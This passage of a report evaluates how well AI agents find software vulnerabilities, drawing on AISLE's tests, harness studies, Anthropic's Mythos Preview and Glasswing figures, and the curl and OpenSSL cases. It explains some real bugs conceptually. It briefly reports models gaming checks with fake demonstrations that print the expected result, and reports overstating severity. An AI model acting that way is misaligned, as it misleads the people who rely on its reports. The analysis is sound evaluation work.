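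After publication, an outside reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the patched function. Fort, who founded AISLE, then ran each model three times on both versions of the function. A few of Gemma's runs are missing.

| Single call, one function | Flagged the old version | Cleared the patched version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
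| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Every run on the old version found the flaw, but 13 of the 19 runs on the patched version reported one too. Most of these false alarms rested on the same argument, that an attacker could send a negative length, which would pass the new check because it is smaller than the limit. The length can't be negative, because FreeBSD declares it as an unsigned number in another file. A model that could search the repository might have found that declaration. But a model could also have rejected the argument without searching, since C would treat the length as unsigned in this comparison anyway.

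For the second test in *System Over Model*, Fort used a pipeline called nano-analyzer. One model call writes a security briefing about a file, including where untrusted input enters. Another looks for flaws, using prompts tuned for memory errors in C. The findings then go through five rounds of sceptical review, with text searches of the repository, before a final call selects which to keep. The pipeline never runs the program. Fort gave it the whole 1,653-line file and again ran each model three times on each version.

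| Pipeline, whole file | Found the flaw in the old version | Did not report it in the patched version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

False alarms about this flaw nearly disappeared, but the pipeline missed the real flaw in 5 of 18 runs. Only the two GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-32B took part in both tests. In the single call, they flagged the old version in 9 of 9 runs and the patched one in 4 of 9. In the pipeline, they flagged the old version in 6 of 9 and the patched one in 1 of 9. The difference was 5 in 9 both times, so on this small sample, the pipeline made the models flag both versions less often without making them better at telling the two apart.

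That comparison is a little unfair to the pipeline, which had to find the flaw in a much larger file without being told where the length came from. It also favors the pipeline in one way, because the second test counts a patched file as cleared if no finding concerns this flaw, even if the pipeline reported others. Since the amount of code, the prompts, the review and the searching all changed together, we can't tell which of them removed the false alarms.

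AISLE has a commercial interest in the result because it builds its own system for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Fort uses these tests to argue that the system around a model matters more than the model. GPT-OSS-20B's results support his argument, since it judged the patched code safe in none of its single calls and in all of its pipeline runs. But GPT-OSS-120B made no mistakes in either test, so the choice of model clearly mattered too.

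The FreeBSD flaw is also an easy one. Only GPT-OSS-120B fully explained a subtler OpenBSD bug in a single call. That bug involves numbers that wrap around when they get too large. Qwen3-32B, which had found the FreeBSD flaw every time, labeled the OpenBSD code safe. Fort also tried the pipeline on flaws that AISLE had found in the encryption library OpenSSL, and it reliably detected only a handful of them. He published the transcripts and the scanner's code so others can check these results.

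### Which models does a better harness help?

AISLE's tests don't show whether strong models need as much help as weak ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, studied this on a production program whose flaws were not public at the time, with about 150 files to investigate. They used DeepSec, an open-source scanner that sends agents to examine suspicious files and then has the same model review the findings. They ran four models as agents in every condition, so the experiment tests the effect of prompts and context rather than tools.

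The minimal prompt contained only a request to find vulnerabilities in a file. The engineered prompt added a role, a table of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. The third condition added a map, generated by the code-analysis tool CodeQL, of which functions call each other and where outside data enters. The results table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs, with the share of false or unresolved reports in brackets.

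| | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10%) | 86.5 (7%) | 80.0 (5%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18%) | 91.5 (11%) | 87.0 (18%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13%) | 71.5 (28%) | 42.0 (29%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 (32%) | 21.0 (21%) | 25.5 (33%) |

The middle column shows that the engineered prompt alone helped all four models. Adding the code map to that prompt helped only Gemma, and the other three found fewer flaws with the map than without it. Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the difference between the first and last columns, where Gemma found nearly twice as many flaws and GPT-5.5 found the same number. That difference suggests that context helps weaker models most, but the prompt changed between those columns as well.

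The map probably doesn't account for all of GLM-5.1's drop from 71.5 to 42. The model's runs cost about $71 each with the engineered prompt, $24 when the map was included, and $13 with the minimal prompt, so it seems to have done much more work in the runs where it found the most. Results also varied by chance. With the minimal prompt, a model's yield could change by a third from one run to the next.

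In a second experiment, the map seemed to help every model slightly. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave the agents 21 C and C++ files, each with a known flaw, without describing the flaw. With the map, Composer-2.5 found 19 of the flaws instead of 17, GPT-5.5 found 15 instead of 14, GLM-5.1 found 10 instead of 8, and Gemma found 5 instead of 4. Even with the map, the best model found almost four times as many flaws as the weakest.

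Harnesses with similar tools can also produce different results. *VulnGym* (2026) ran three models in three coding harnesses, all limited to commands that read and search files. On one measure of finding flaws in hard cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 9.7 percent in Claude Code and 22.6 percent in OpenHands, while GLM-5.2 scored 12.9 percent in Claude Code and 6.5 percent in OpenHands. The percentages are consistent with a set of 31 cases. If that is the size of the set, the scores differ by only four cases for DeepSeek and two for GLM, which could be due to chance.

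## How can an unreliable detector lead to real bugs?

A detector that is usually wrong can still be useful in a search if something else rejects its false reports cheaply.

### The arithmetic of a search

Suppose a program has 35,000 files and 35 of them contain a bug that the search could find. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A detector flags 60 percent of the buggy files and 50 percent of the others. A check then passes 90 percent of the real bugs and 0.1 percent of the false alarms.

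| | Files with a bug | Files without one | Share with a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35 | 34,965 | 0.1% |
| After the detector | 21 | about 17,500 | 0.12% |
| After the check | about 19 | about 17 | 52% |

The detector's list is almost worthless on its own, but checking it leaves about 36 reports, half of them real. The odds that a given file has a bug start at 1 to 999. The detector flags buggy files 1.2 times as often as other files, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. The check passes real bugs 900 times as often as false alarms, which multiplies the odds by another 900 and makes them about even.

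This detector therefore does very little. If it flagged half of all files at random, the check would still confirm about 16 real bugs. Without any detector, checking every file would confirm 31 or 32 and let through 35 false alarms. A detector with no signal just leaves out files at random, so the finds come entirely from the check and the number of attempts. If a detector has some signal, it saves money by reducing the number of files to check.

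The security company Theori, which came third in the DARPA contest that Team Atlanta also entered, built a search like this. Theori (2025) describes four stages:

1. Language models and a conventional code analyser called Infer list possible bugs. In one mode, the model sees a single function with little other context, much as in a function-level benchmark. About 99.9 percent of Infer's reports were false.
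2. A model rates how likely each report is to be real, at a cost of about $0.001 per report.
3. An agent that can browse the source code investigates the top 20 percent, at about $0.50 per report.
4. Another agent tries to write an input that triggers the bug, and the system runs the program to see if it crashes.

For 10,000 reports, the second stage would cost about $10 and the third about $1,000. Sending every report to the agent would cost $5,000. The cheap rating is useful if it puts most of the real bugs in the top fifth, even if it is often wrong about individual reports.

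The invented example's most generous assumption is that the check passes 90 percent of real bugs. An execution check needs an input that triggers the fault, and an agent may fail to write one even when the bug is real. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced only 56 of 100 known Linux kernel bugs. At that rate, the check would confirm about 12 of the 21 flagged bugs instead of 19.

### Repeated attempts

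If a model has a 5 percent chance of finding a bug in one run, the chance that 50 independent runs all miss it is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. The chance that at least one run finds it is therefore about 92 percent.

Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, measured how often models find a known flaw in real code. He had found the flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It allowed the kernel to keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. He gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of the surrounding code, told it to look for this type of mistake, and ran it 100 times without tools. It found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. It also made 28 false reports. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none.

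Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, but another report described a similar flaw that he had not known about. He estimated about one real report for every 50 false ones, and he had to read the reports himself to find the new flaw. A majority vote across the runs would have rejected both flaws. He later wrote that "99% nonsense" is acceptable if some mechanism can verify the results.

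The 92 percent figure assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the model finds one in ten bugs on half of its runs and never finds the rest. Its average success rate is still 5 percent, but 50 runs will find only a tenth of the bugs.

Real results look more like this second case. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries each would solve 96 percent of them, but the measured rates implied only 61 percent. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

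The Linux agents in *Patch-to-PoC* also kept failing on the same bugs. A second run reproduced 52 of the 100 bugs, and the two runs together reproduced 63. If the runs' results had been independent, together they would have reproduced about 79. A third attempt at the remaining bugs added one more, and further attempts added none.

Sometimes the bug never reaches the model. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library. A set of rules first selected candidates for a model to judge, and the model gave 93.1 percent of the 8,115 candidates the same verdict in all ten scans. Developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, but the rules had selected only five of them, so running the model again could not have found the other 16.

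Changing the model or the code it sees can help more than repeating the same run. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested models eight times each on the OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Opus 4.6 missed the flaw all eight times when given the whole file, but described at least two of its three parts every time when given only the vulnerable function. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same function, missed the flaw every time. Semgrep has an interest in this result because it sells a code scanner that can select code for a model in this way. The test included no harmless functions, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the models would have raised.

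Anthropic's researchers pointed each agent at a different file, while Theori ran three different models side by side to write inputs that would crash the program. A second model does not always help much, though. In Iyengar's mathematics data, Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems as Llama.

More attempts also give false alarms more chances to get through. If someone repeated the invented scan 50 times, with independent results, the check would confirm nearly all 35 real bugs but also pass about 860 harmless files. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar trade-off in programming tasks with imperfect tests. If a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all models.

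How much an agent gains from extra attempts depends on the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave agents twelve Windows components without their source code and asked for every crash they could cause. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ran 13,283 experiments, which produced 431 crashes and led to 116 distinct bugs. It found 51 bugs in the first third of its budget, 22 in the second and 43 in the last. xAI's Grok 4.7 found 18 bugs in the first third, 6 in the second and 1 in the last. It kept submitting reports, but the share that described a new, valid bug fell from 100 percent to 8 percent.

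### Telling a bug from ordinary code

A pair test measures whether a model can distinguish a buggy function from its fixed version. An agent searching for undiscovered bugs mostly has to distinguish buggy code from ordinary code, because the fixed versions don't exist yet. A model that flags `greet` both with and without its length check fails the pair test, but it could still direct an agent to the unfixed `greet` if it doesn't flag the thousands of functions that only add numbers or format dates.

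A model that flags 90 percent of vulnerable functions, 90 percent of their patched versions and 10 percent of ordinary functions would have a net score of zero. In a program with 35,000 functions, 35 of them vulnerable, it would still flag 31 or 32 of the vulnerable ones, along with about 3,500 others. An agent that examined only the flagged functions could skip nine tenths of the program and miss three or four bugs.

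A model that flags both versions in a pair may have recognised risky code and overlooked the fix, or it may flag nearly everything. Its flag rate on ordinary functions would help distinguish these cases, but a test made only of pairs can't measure that rate. No published study seems to have measured it for the leading models of 2026 with a yes-or-no question about a single function, so the evidence that flags concentrate on buggy code is indirect.

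In the PrimeVul paper, a small model called StarCoder2, trained on the PrimeVul dataset, correctly labeled both a vulnerable function and its patched version in just 2.3 percent of pairs. On the full test set, where 2.7 percent of functions are vulnerable, its F1 was 18. That requires a precision of at least 9.9 percent, so the functions it flagged were at least 3.7 times as likely as the average function to be labeled vulnerable in the dataset. The model may have learned only which kinds of function developers tend to fix, but even that would help a search for bugs.

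Models can also narrow down which functions to check before anyone asks whether the code is vulnerable. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) searched 35 projects that each had a known flaw in access control or in protecting private information. It removed irrelevant code with keyword rules and had a model rank the remaining functions by their names and the functions they call. This reduced 186,859 functions, counted over two passes, to 6,112 and kept all 35 vulnerable ones. A random selection of that size would have included about one. The keyword rules account for part of the reduction, and 28 of the flaws came from an existing public dataset, so the model may have known about some of them.

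Agents also tend to read the functions that contain bugs. Models in the Windows experiment inspected 9 to 27 percent of a component's functions on average, but 47 to 89 percent of the functions in which some model found a bug. Part of that gap is circular, because a model can't report a bug in a function it never reads. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for each model, using only the buggy functions it had not reported itself. Models still inspected these 3.0 to 6.9 times as often as other functions.

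These models seem much better at choosing which functions to inspect than at recognising the bugs in them. GLM 5.3 inspected 113 of the 154 buggy functions but reported bugs in only 13.

In Anthropic's searches with Mythos, Carlini and colleagues had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would find it.

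### What a crash proves

For memory errors, running the code to check each report can remove nearly all invented bugs. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and Mozilla confirmed every one, which Carlini and colleagues credit to AddressSanitizer. But Anthropic's March report counted only 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, so most of the 112 were apparently real bugs but not security flaws.

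A crash can also come from a test program that misuses the code, as in the earlier example of calling `greet` directly with a length of 200. This is common when testers fuzz a library (a collection of functions for other programs to use), because they have to write a small program, called a fuzz driver, to pass the fuzzer's data to the library.

Automatically written fuzzing drivers often misuse the library they test. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes a system that found 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes in 11 projects. The false crashes came mainly from calling internal functions in the wrong state or with invalid values. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports that between 94 and 99.7 percent of the crashes from three earlier tools were false alarms. The paper's own agent looked up how the library's functions were meant to be used, which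 reduced the rate to 20 percent. In 12 of the remaining false alarms, the agent had failed to find the relevant rule in the documentation.

False crash reports caused by mistakes in the fuzz driver are hard to dismiss quickly because the sanitizer output is genuine. Researchers contacted the maintainers of 50 open-source projects for *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026). The maintainers' main concern was trust, since earlier tools had sent them many reports whose convincing sanitizer output turned out to come from driver mistakes.

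A language model can also pass a weak check without triggering the flaw. *PoC-Gym* (2026) describes demonstrations that just printed the expected result, or that attacked their own copy of the vulnerable code instead of the real program. Others used a feature as intended and presented the normal result as an attack. A check therefore has to confirm that the demonstration triggers the flaw in the real program, in a way an attacker could.

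Checks can also reject real bugs. Kim and colleagues replayed every crashing input four times on fresh machines. For 62 of the 248 bugs they accepted, the main input crashed Windows in only some of the replays. A single replay would have missed about 11 percent of the valid reports. They also classed 70 of the 248 as causing only a crash, with no sign that an attacker could read or corrupt memory.

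A working exploit is stronger evidence than a crash because it shows what an attacker can do. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in FreeBSD that someone reading the source might have judged harmless, because compilers often place a guard value, called a stack canary, next to a buffer to detect overflows. But FreeBSD's settings add one only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and this buffer was an array of integers. Carlini and colleagues say they only learned that the usual defences didn't apply because the model tried to exploit the flaw.

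### Bugs that cause no crash

No sanitizer can detect a missing permission check. Armillotta and colleagues give an example from libvirt, which manages virtual machines. One of its functions sets how long libvirt waits for a reply from software inside a virtual machine. Similar functions that change settings first reject callers with read-only access, but this one didn't, so a read-only user could set the wait to zero and disrupt the service. The program makes no invalid memory accesses, and every line of the function works as intended.

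A tester could check for this flaw by connecting as a read-only user and calling the function. But they would first have to know that the call should fail, and that rule appears only in other functions in libvirt's code. Anthropic's researchers had the same difficulty with Mythos Preview. They report that it found many logic flaws, including ways to log in without a password, but that they couldn't confirm these as reliably as memory errors, which they could confirm almost perfectly.

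Antaeus checks its model's warnings by comparing similar operations in the program instead of executing the code. The model lists the conditions that would make an operation safe and identifies those the code fails to meet. If the model reports the same unmet condition for many similar operations, Antaeus treats the practice as a project convention and discards those warnings. This removed about a quarter of the false alarms without losing any of the known flaws it had found.

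Using Opus 4.7, Antaeus identified and explained 20 of the 35 known flaws in at least one of three runs. It still left far more false alarms than an execution check would, averaging 342 per run in one project. Some of these may describe real flaws that nobody has confirmed, but a person would have to read them all to find out.

### AISLE's scan of the FreeBSD kernel

AISLE's scan of FreeBSD also had no execution check, although it targeted memory errors. Fort ran nano-analyzer on the kernel's source directory, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours with GPT-5.4-nano, which was OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all his other tests that weekend cost less than $100 in total.

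Hundreds of findings survived the automated triage. Fort sorted them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 more closely using coding assistants. He writes that a number of them were real but gives no count. He reported two bugs in code used by FreeBSD's network file system, and the maintainer confirmed the first. He also reported a roughly 26-year-old memory error in networking code, with an input that triggered an AddressSanitizer overflow report. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* later said that maintainers had confirmed and patched bugs from the scan, including the 26-year-old one.

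The scan shows that a cheap model can find a few real bugs in a very large program if someone reviews its highest-ranked candidates. Nobody can calculate how well the detector or the triage worked without knowing how many of the 30 to 40 candidates were false alarms and how many real bugs were further down the list.

AISLE also says the scan of the full kernel reproduced the FreeBSD flaw found by Mythos Preview. But in the test Fort described, the models received only the file containing that flaw. He argued that scanning a whole directory would give the same result because the program handles each file separately.

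clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, tried this on the roughly 50 files in the part of the kernel that contains the flaw. The rerun used two open models, both of which had found the flaw when given only its file.

| | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible bugs after the scan | 157 | 173 |
| Findings that passed triage | 30 | 21 |
| What happened to the known flaw | Dropped during the scan | Dropped during triage |
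| Repeat tests that kept the known flaw | 17 of 17 | 11 of 14 |
| Findings left after an added reachability stage | 5 | 4 |

Gemma missed the flaw because it described a length check that the code doesn't contain. GPT-OSS-20B found the flaw, but its three triage votes were "uncertain", "valid" and "uncertain", so the program discarded the finding. The repeat tests suggest that Gemma's miss was due to chance and that Fort was roughly right about handling files separately.

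The false alarms were a bigger problem. clearbluejar read all 30 of Gemma's findings and judged only one to be a real defect, a deadlock unrelated to the known flaw. Even if the known flaw had passed triage, a reviewer would have had to pick it out from about 30 other reports. Gemma left more than ten times as many findings per line of code as Fort's scan of the whole kernel. The two scans used different models, though, and code that handles network messages probably gives a scanner more to flag than most kernel code.

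In the added reachability stage, the same models had to trace each finding back to a point where outside data enters, look up the callers, and check whether an attacker controls the relevant length. This removed 25 of Gemma's 30 findings, though the remaining five still needed checking by hand. The known flaw wasn't among the 30, so clearbluejar put it through the new stage separately, and it survived all five times. That is encouraging, but one flaw is too few to show how many other real bugs the stage would discard.

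## How strong is the evidence from bugs found in real software?

When developers confirm and fix a bug that an agent reported, they show that it was real. If nobody had published the bug before, the model can't have learned the answer in training, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues now prefer searches for new bugs to benchmarks of known flaws. But a list of confirmed bugs leaves out runs that found nothing, rejected reports and missed bugs. Only a few of the companies running these searches have published figures for any of these.

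### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Opus 4.6's 500 finds in February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model had needed little or no prompting. Anthropic did not say how many runs that search took. Two months later, it used the same simple harness with Mythos Preview. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment without internet access that held the program and its source code. The agent started from its assigned file, guessed at possible flaws and ran the program to test each guess. A final agent then had to confirm that each reported bug was "real and interesting", to filter out genuine but minor bugs.

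The OpenBSD flaw shows how subtle some of the finds were. It is in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to deliver data complete and in order. The receiving computer tells the sender which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the holes between them. An attack combines three facts:

1. OpenBSD checks that the end of an acknowledged range is plausible, but not the start.
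2. If one message deletes the only hole in the list and also adds a new hole, the code writes through a null pointer and the machine crashes.
3. For both to happen, the start of the range has to be no higher than the hole and also higher than every byte acknowledged so far. No number can be both, but OpenBSD compares positions by subtracting them as 32-bit numbers and checking the sign. If the start is about 2^31 bytes away from the real data, the subtraction wraps around and both comparisons come out true.

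An attacker could use this to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP. The mistake had been there for 27 years.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that fuzzers and reviewers had missed for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table has 16-bit entries, and the value 65,535 means a block belongs to no slice. Real videos use a handful of slices per frame. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 of them, the last one gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty entry as a real neighbouring block and writes outside its memory. A fuzzer would be very unlikely to build such a frame by chance. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw critical because they thought it would be hard to exploit.

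They also reported what the searches of these two programs cost. The thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen other findings, at an average of a few hundred dollars per finding before review. The several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

In a broader internal test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash in each run from 1 to 5 by severity. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the second and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two, and took full control of the program in ten cases. Both models had the same targets, so most of the difference probably comes from the models. Even Mythos Preview caused no crash in more than 90 percent of its runs, though many of the entry points may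 have had no bug to find.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Developers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic kept the details of the others secret so that attackers could not use them. It published cryptographic hashes of some reports. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, which Anthropic can use later to prove that it had the report in April, but not that the report is correct.

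### How many of Mythos Preview's reports are true?

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside the model to give selected companies access to it and to scan open-source software. The scan had covered more than 1,000 projects by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Six outside security firms try to reproduce the findings and judge whether they are real, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with those for May, as Openwall (2026) and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* recorded them.

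| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

For an automated search, 94 percent is a very high share of valid reports. In 2025, Heelan used o3 without tools and estimated that it produced one real report for every 50 false ones.

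However, the figure covers only a sixth of the candidates, and these are not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or highly severe. In May, as Help Net Security pointed out, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. By November the outside firms had not reviewed 31,590, though maintainers had received some of those directly. The share of all candidates that are valid could be anywhere from 16 percent, if all 31,590 were false, to 99 percent, if all were true. Neither extreme is likely, but the published figures don't narrow the range.

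Anthropic also defines "valid" generously, counting bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers decline to fix because they fall outside what the project tries to protect against. The firms give their verdicts before the maintainers do, so Anthropic has to rely on the firms. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

Mythos Preview's severity ratings were much less accurate than its findings. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62.4 percent. The ratings had looked more accurate in April, when Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with them in 89 percent of 198 reports.

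Maintainers were harsher still about the severity ratings. Help Net Security, using figures from the software security company Echo, reported on 27 of the findings that had received CVE numbers. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, and only one of those ratings held. The model had overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 and understated the severity of one. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) covers a larger set of findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers.

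One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal Server, which runs long tasks for other programs. Mythos Preview rated the flaw critical and reported that an attacker could take control of other users' tasks. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. A repository doesn't show who holds such credentials in practice, so an agent can have all the code it needs to find a flaw and still lack the information to judge how serious it is.

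### Forty-five reports to curl

In May, Mythos Preview's first five findings in curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, included one low-severity vulnerability, according to the maintainers' public account. Three of the other findings were false and one was an ordinary bug.

The curl project's later experience shows that a search can miss several vulnerabilities. On 24 August, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no issues. AISLE then ran its own system on curl and sent 29 reports. Six of them became CVEs, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and chose to publicise this case, but Stenberg's posts support the main facts.

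Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* in mid-November that Anthropic had since reported a high-severity vulnerability in curl, and that the project had 18 CVEs waiting for its next release. Some of those flaws may be in newer code, but it seems very unlikely that all of them are. A strong model reporting no vulnerabilities in a program is therefore poor evidence that the program has none.

Curl then joined OSS Scanner, which Anthropic had opened in October because people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Projects that sign up check the scanner's findings themselves. The first email to curl reported 45 security vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer (an input or program that demonstrates the fault), according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).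 The scanner rated one medium and the other 44 low, and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately.

By 14 November, Stenberg and his colleagues had confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities. They considered almost all the others "just bugs".

That is 11 percent, compared with 94 percent on the dashboard. The two figures measure different things, since the outside firms mostly review findings with high ratings and count as "valid" some bugs that a project like curl would not call vulnerabilities. But the curl result suggests that the 94 percent would fall if reviewers checked the remaining findings. It also shows the limits of the execution check, since the reproducers could show that something went wrong in curl, but the maintainers still had to decide whether an attacker could gain anything from it.

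### The sceptics' case

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has made the most detailed case against Glasswing. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity argues that the results don't match Anthropic's claims at launch. Garrity found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of those published that year, and evidence that attackers had used two of them. He also went through the ledger, Anthropic's public list of findings that it has reported or plans to report. According to Poireault's summary in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed, 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn.

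Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared them with the dashboard, where Anthropic counts 629 patched findings, including fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. The ledger lists 217 findings as "fixed". Maintainers have patched 12 percent of the findings they received by Anthropic's count, and about 4 percent by VulnCheck's.

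Both shares are low, but many of the reports are recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in early November. A low fix rate could mean that the bugs are unimportant, or that volunteers have more reports than they can handle. In May, Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and that bugs of high or critical severity took an average of two weeks to patch.

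Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, which is weak evidence either way about how dangerous the flaws were. Vulnerabilities are reported privately so that they can be fixed before attackers find them, so a successful programme would also produce very few exploited CVEs. But with so few exploited, the 442 CVEs are not proof of danger either.

Duplicates make up 23 percent of the ledger. VulnCheck takes them as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's findings were waiting for review, although some may be repeats within Anthropic's own list. A flaw that someone else also reported is probably real, so duplicates support the claim that the model finds real bugs but weaken the claim that it finds bugs nobody else would. In September, Garrity had already counted 18 findings that developers patched before Anthropic reported them.

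The main evidence against the sceptics is that maintainers keep accepting the reports. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic reported both results, but Mozilla and Cloudflare had good reason not to waste time on bugs that weren't there.

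Stenberg also rejects calls for curl to ignore AI-assisted reports. He wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that these reports are now typically accurate, if much too wordy, and that curl would betray its users if it ignored real vulnerabilities because of how someone found them. Garrity agrees that AI is a valuable tool for finding vulnerabilities. So the dispute is mostly about how many findings are serious and who should check them, and much less about whether agents can find real bugs.

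### AISLE's twelve out of twelve

AISLE's results on the encryption library OpenSSL have stronger outside confirmation. AISLE announced that its system had found all 12 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's release of 27 January 2026. OpenSSL decides for itself what counts as a vulnerability and publishes who found each one. Its list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, confirms AISLE's part in finding them, but credits at least one of the 12, an overflow in the handling of password-protected key files, jointly to AISLE and an outside finder.

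Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE's summary of the 12 bugs. OpenSSL rated one of them high severity: a memory overflow in message parsing that an attacker might be able to trigger remotely without a valid key. Three of the bugs dated from 1998 to 2000, although testers had fuzzed the library for millions of CPU-hours. In five of the 12 cases, OpenSSL accepted a patch that the AI system had proposed.

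The "twelve out of twelve" figure is the share of bugs fixed in that OpenSSL release that AISLE had reported, not the share of all the bugs OpenSSL contained. The next release, in April, fixed seven more. Fort writes in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE found five of those, including one that Anthropic had found independently. If the other two were already in the code in January, AISLE's search had missed them. A commenter on Schneier's post made the same objection to all such records, arguing that security depends on the vulnerabilities that remain.

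AISLE sells its system, which it calls autonomous, so outsiders can't inspect how it works. The summary that Schneier quotes omits the cost of the search and the number of reports that OpenSSL rejected. The number of rejections matters because 12 accepted reports out of 15 would be an extraordinary result, while 12 out of 1,500 would mean that OpenSSL's developers, or AISLE's own staff, had done most of the sorting of valid reports from invalid ones.

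### How many of Chrome's bugs did AI find?

The largest of these records comes from two Chrome releases that together contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 releases combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* (2026) attributes the fixes to Google's Gemini harness.

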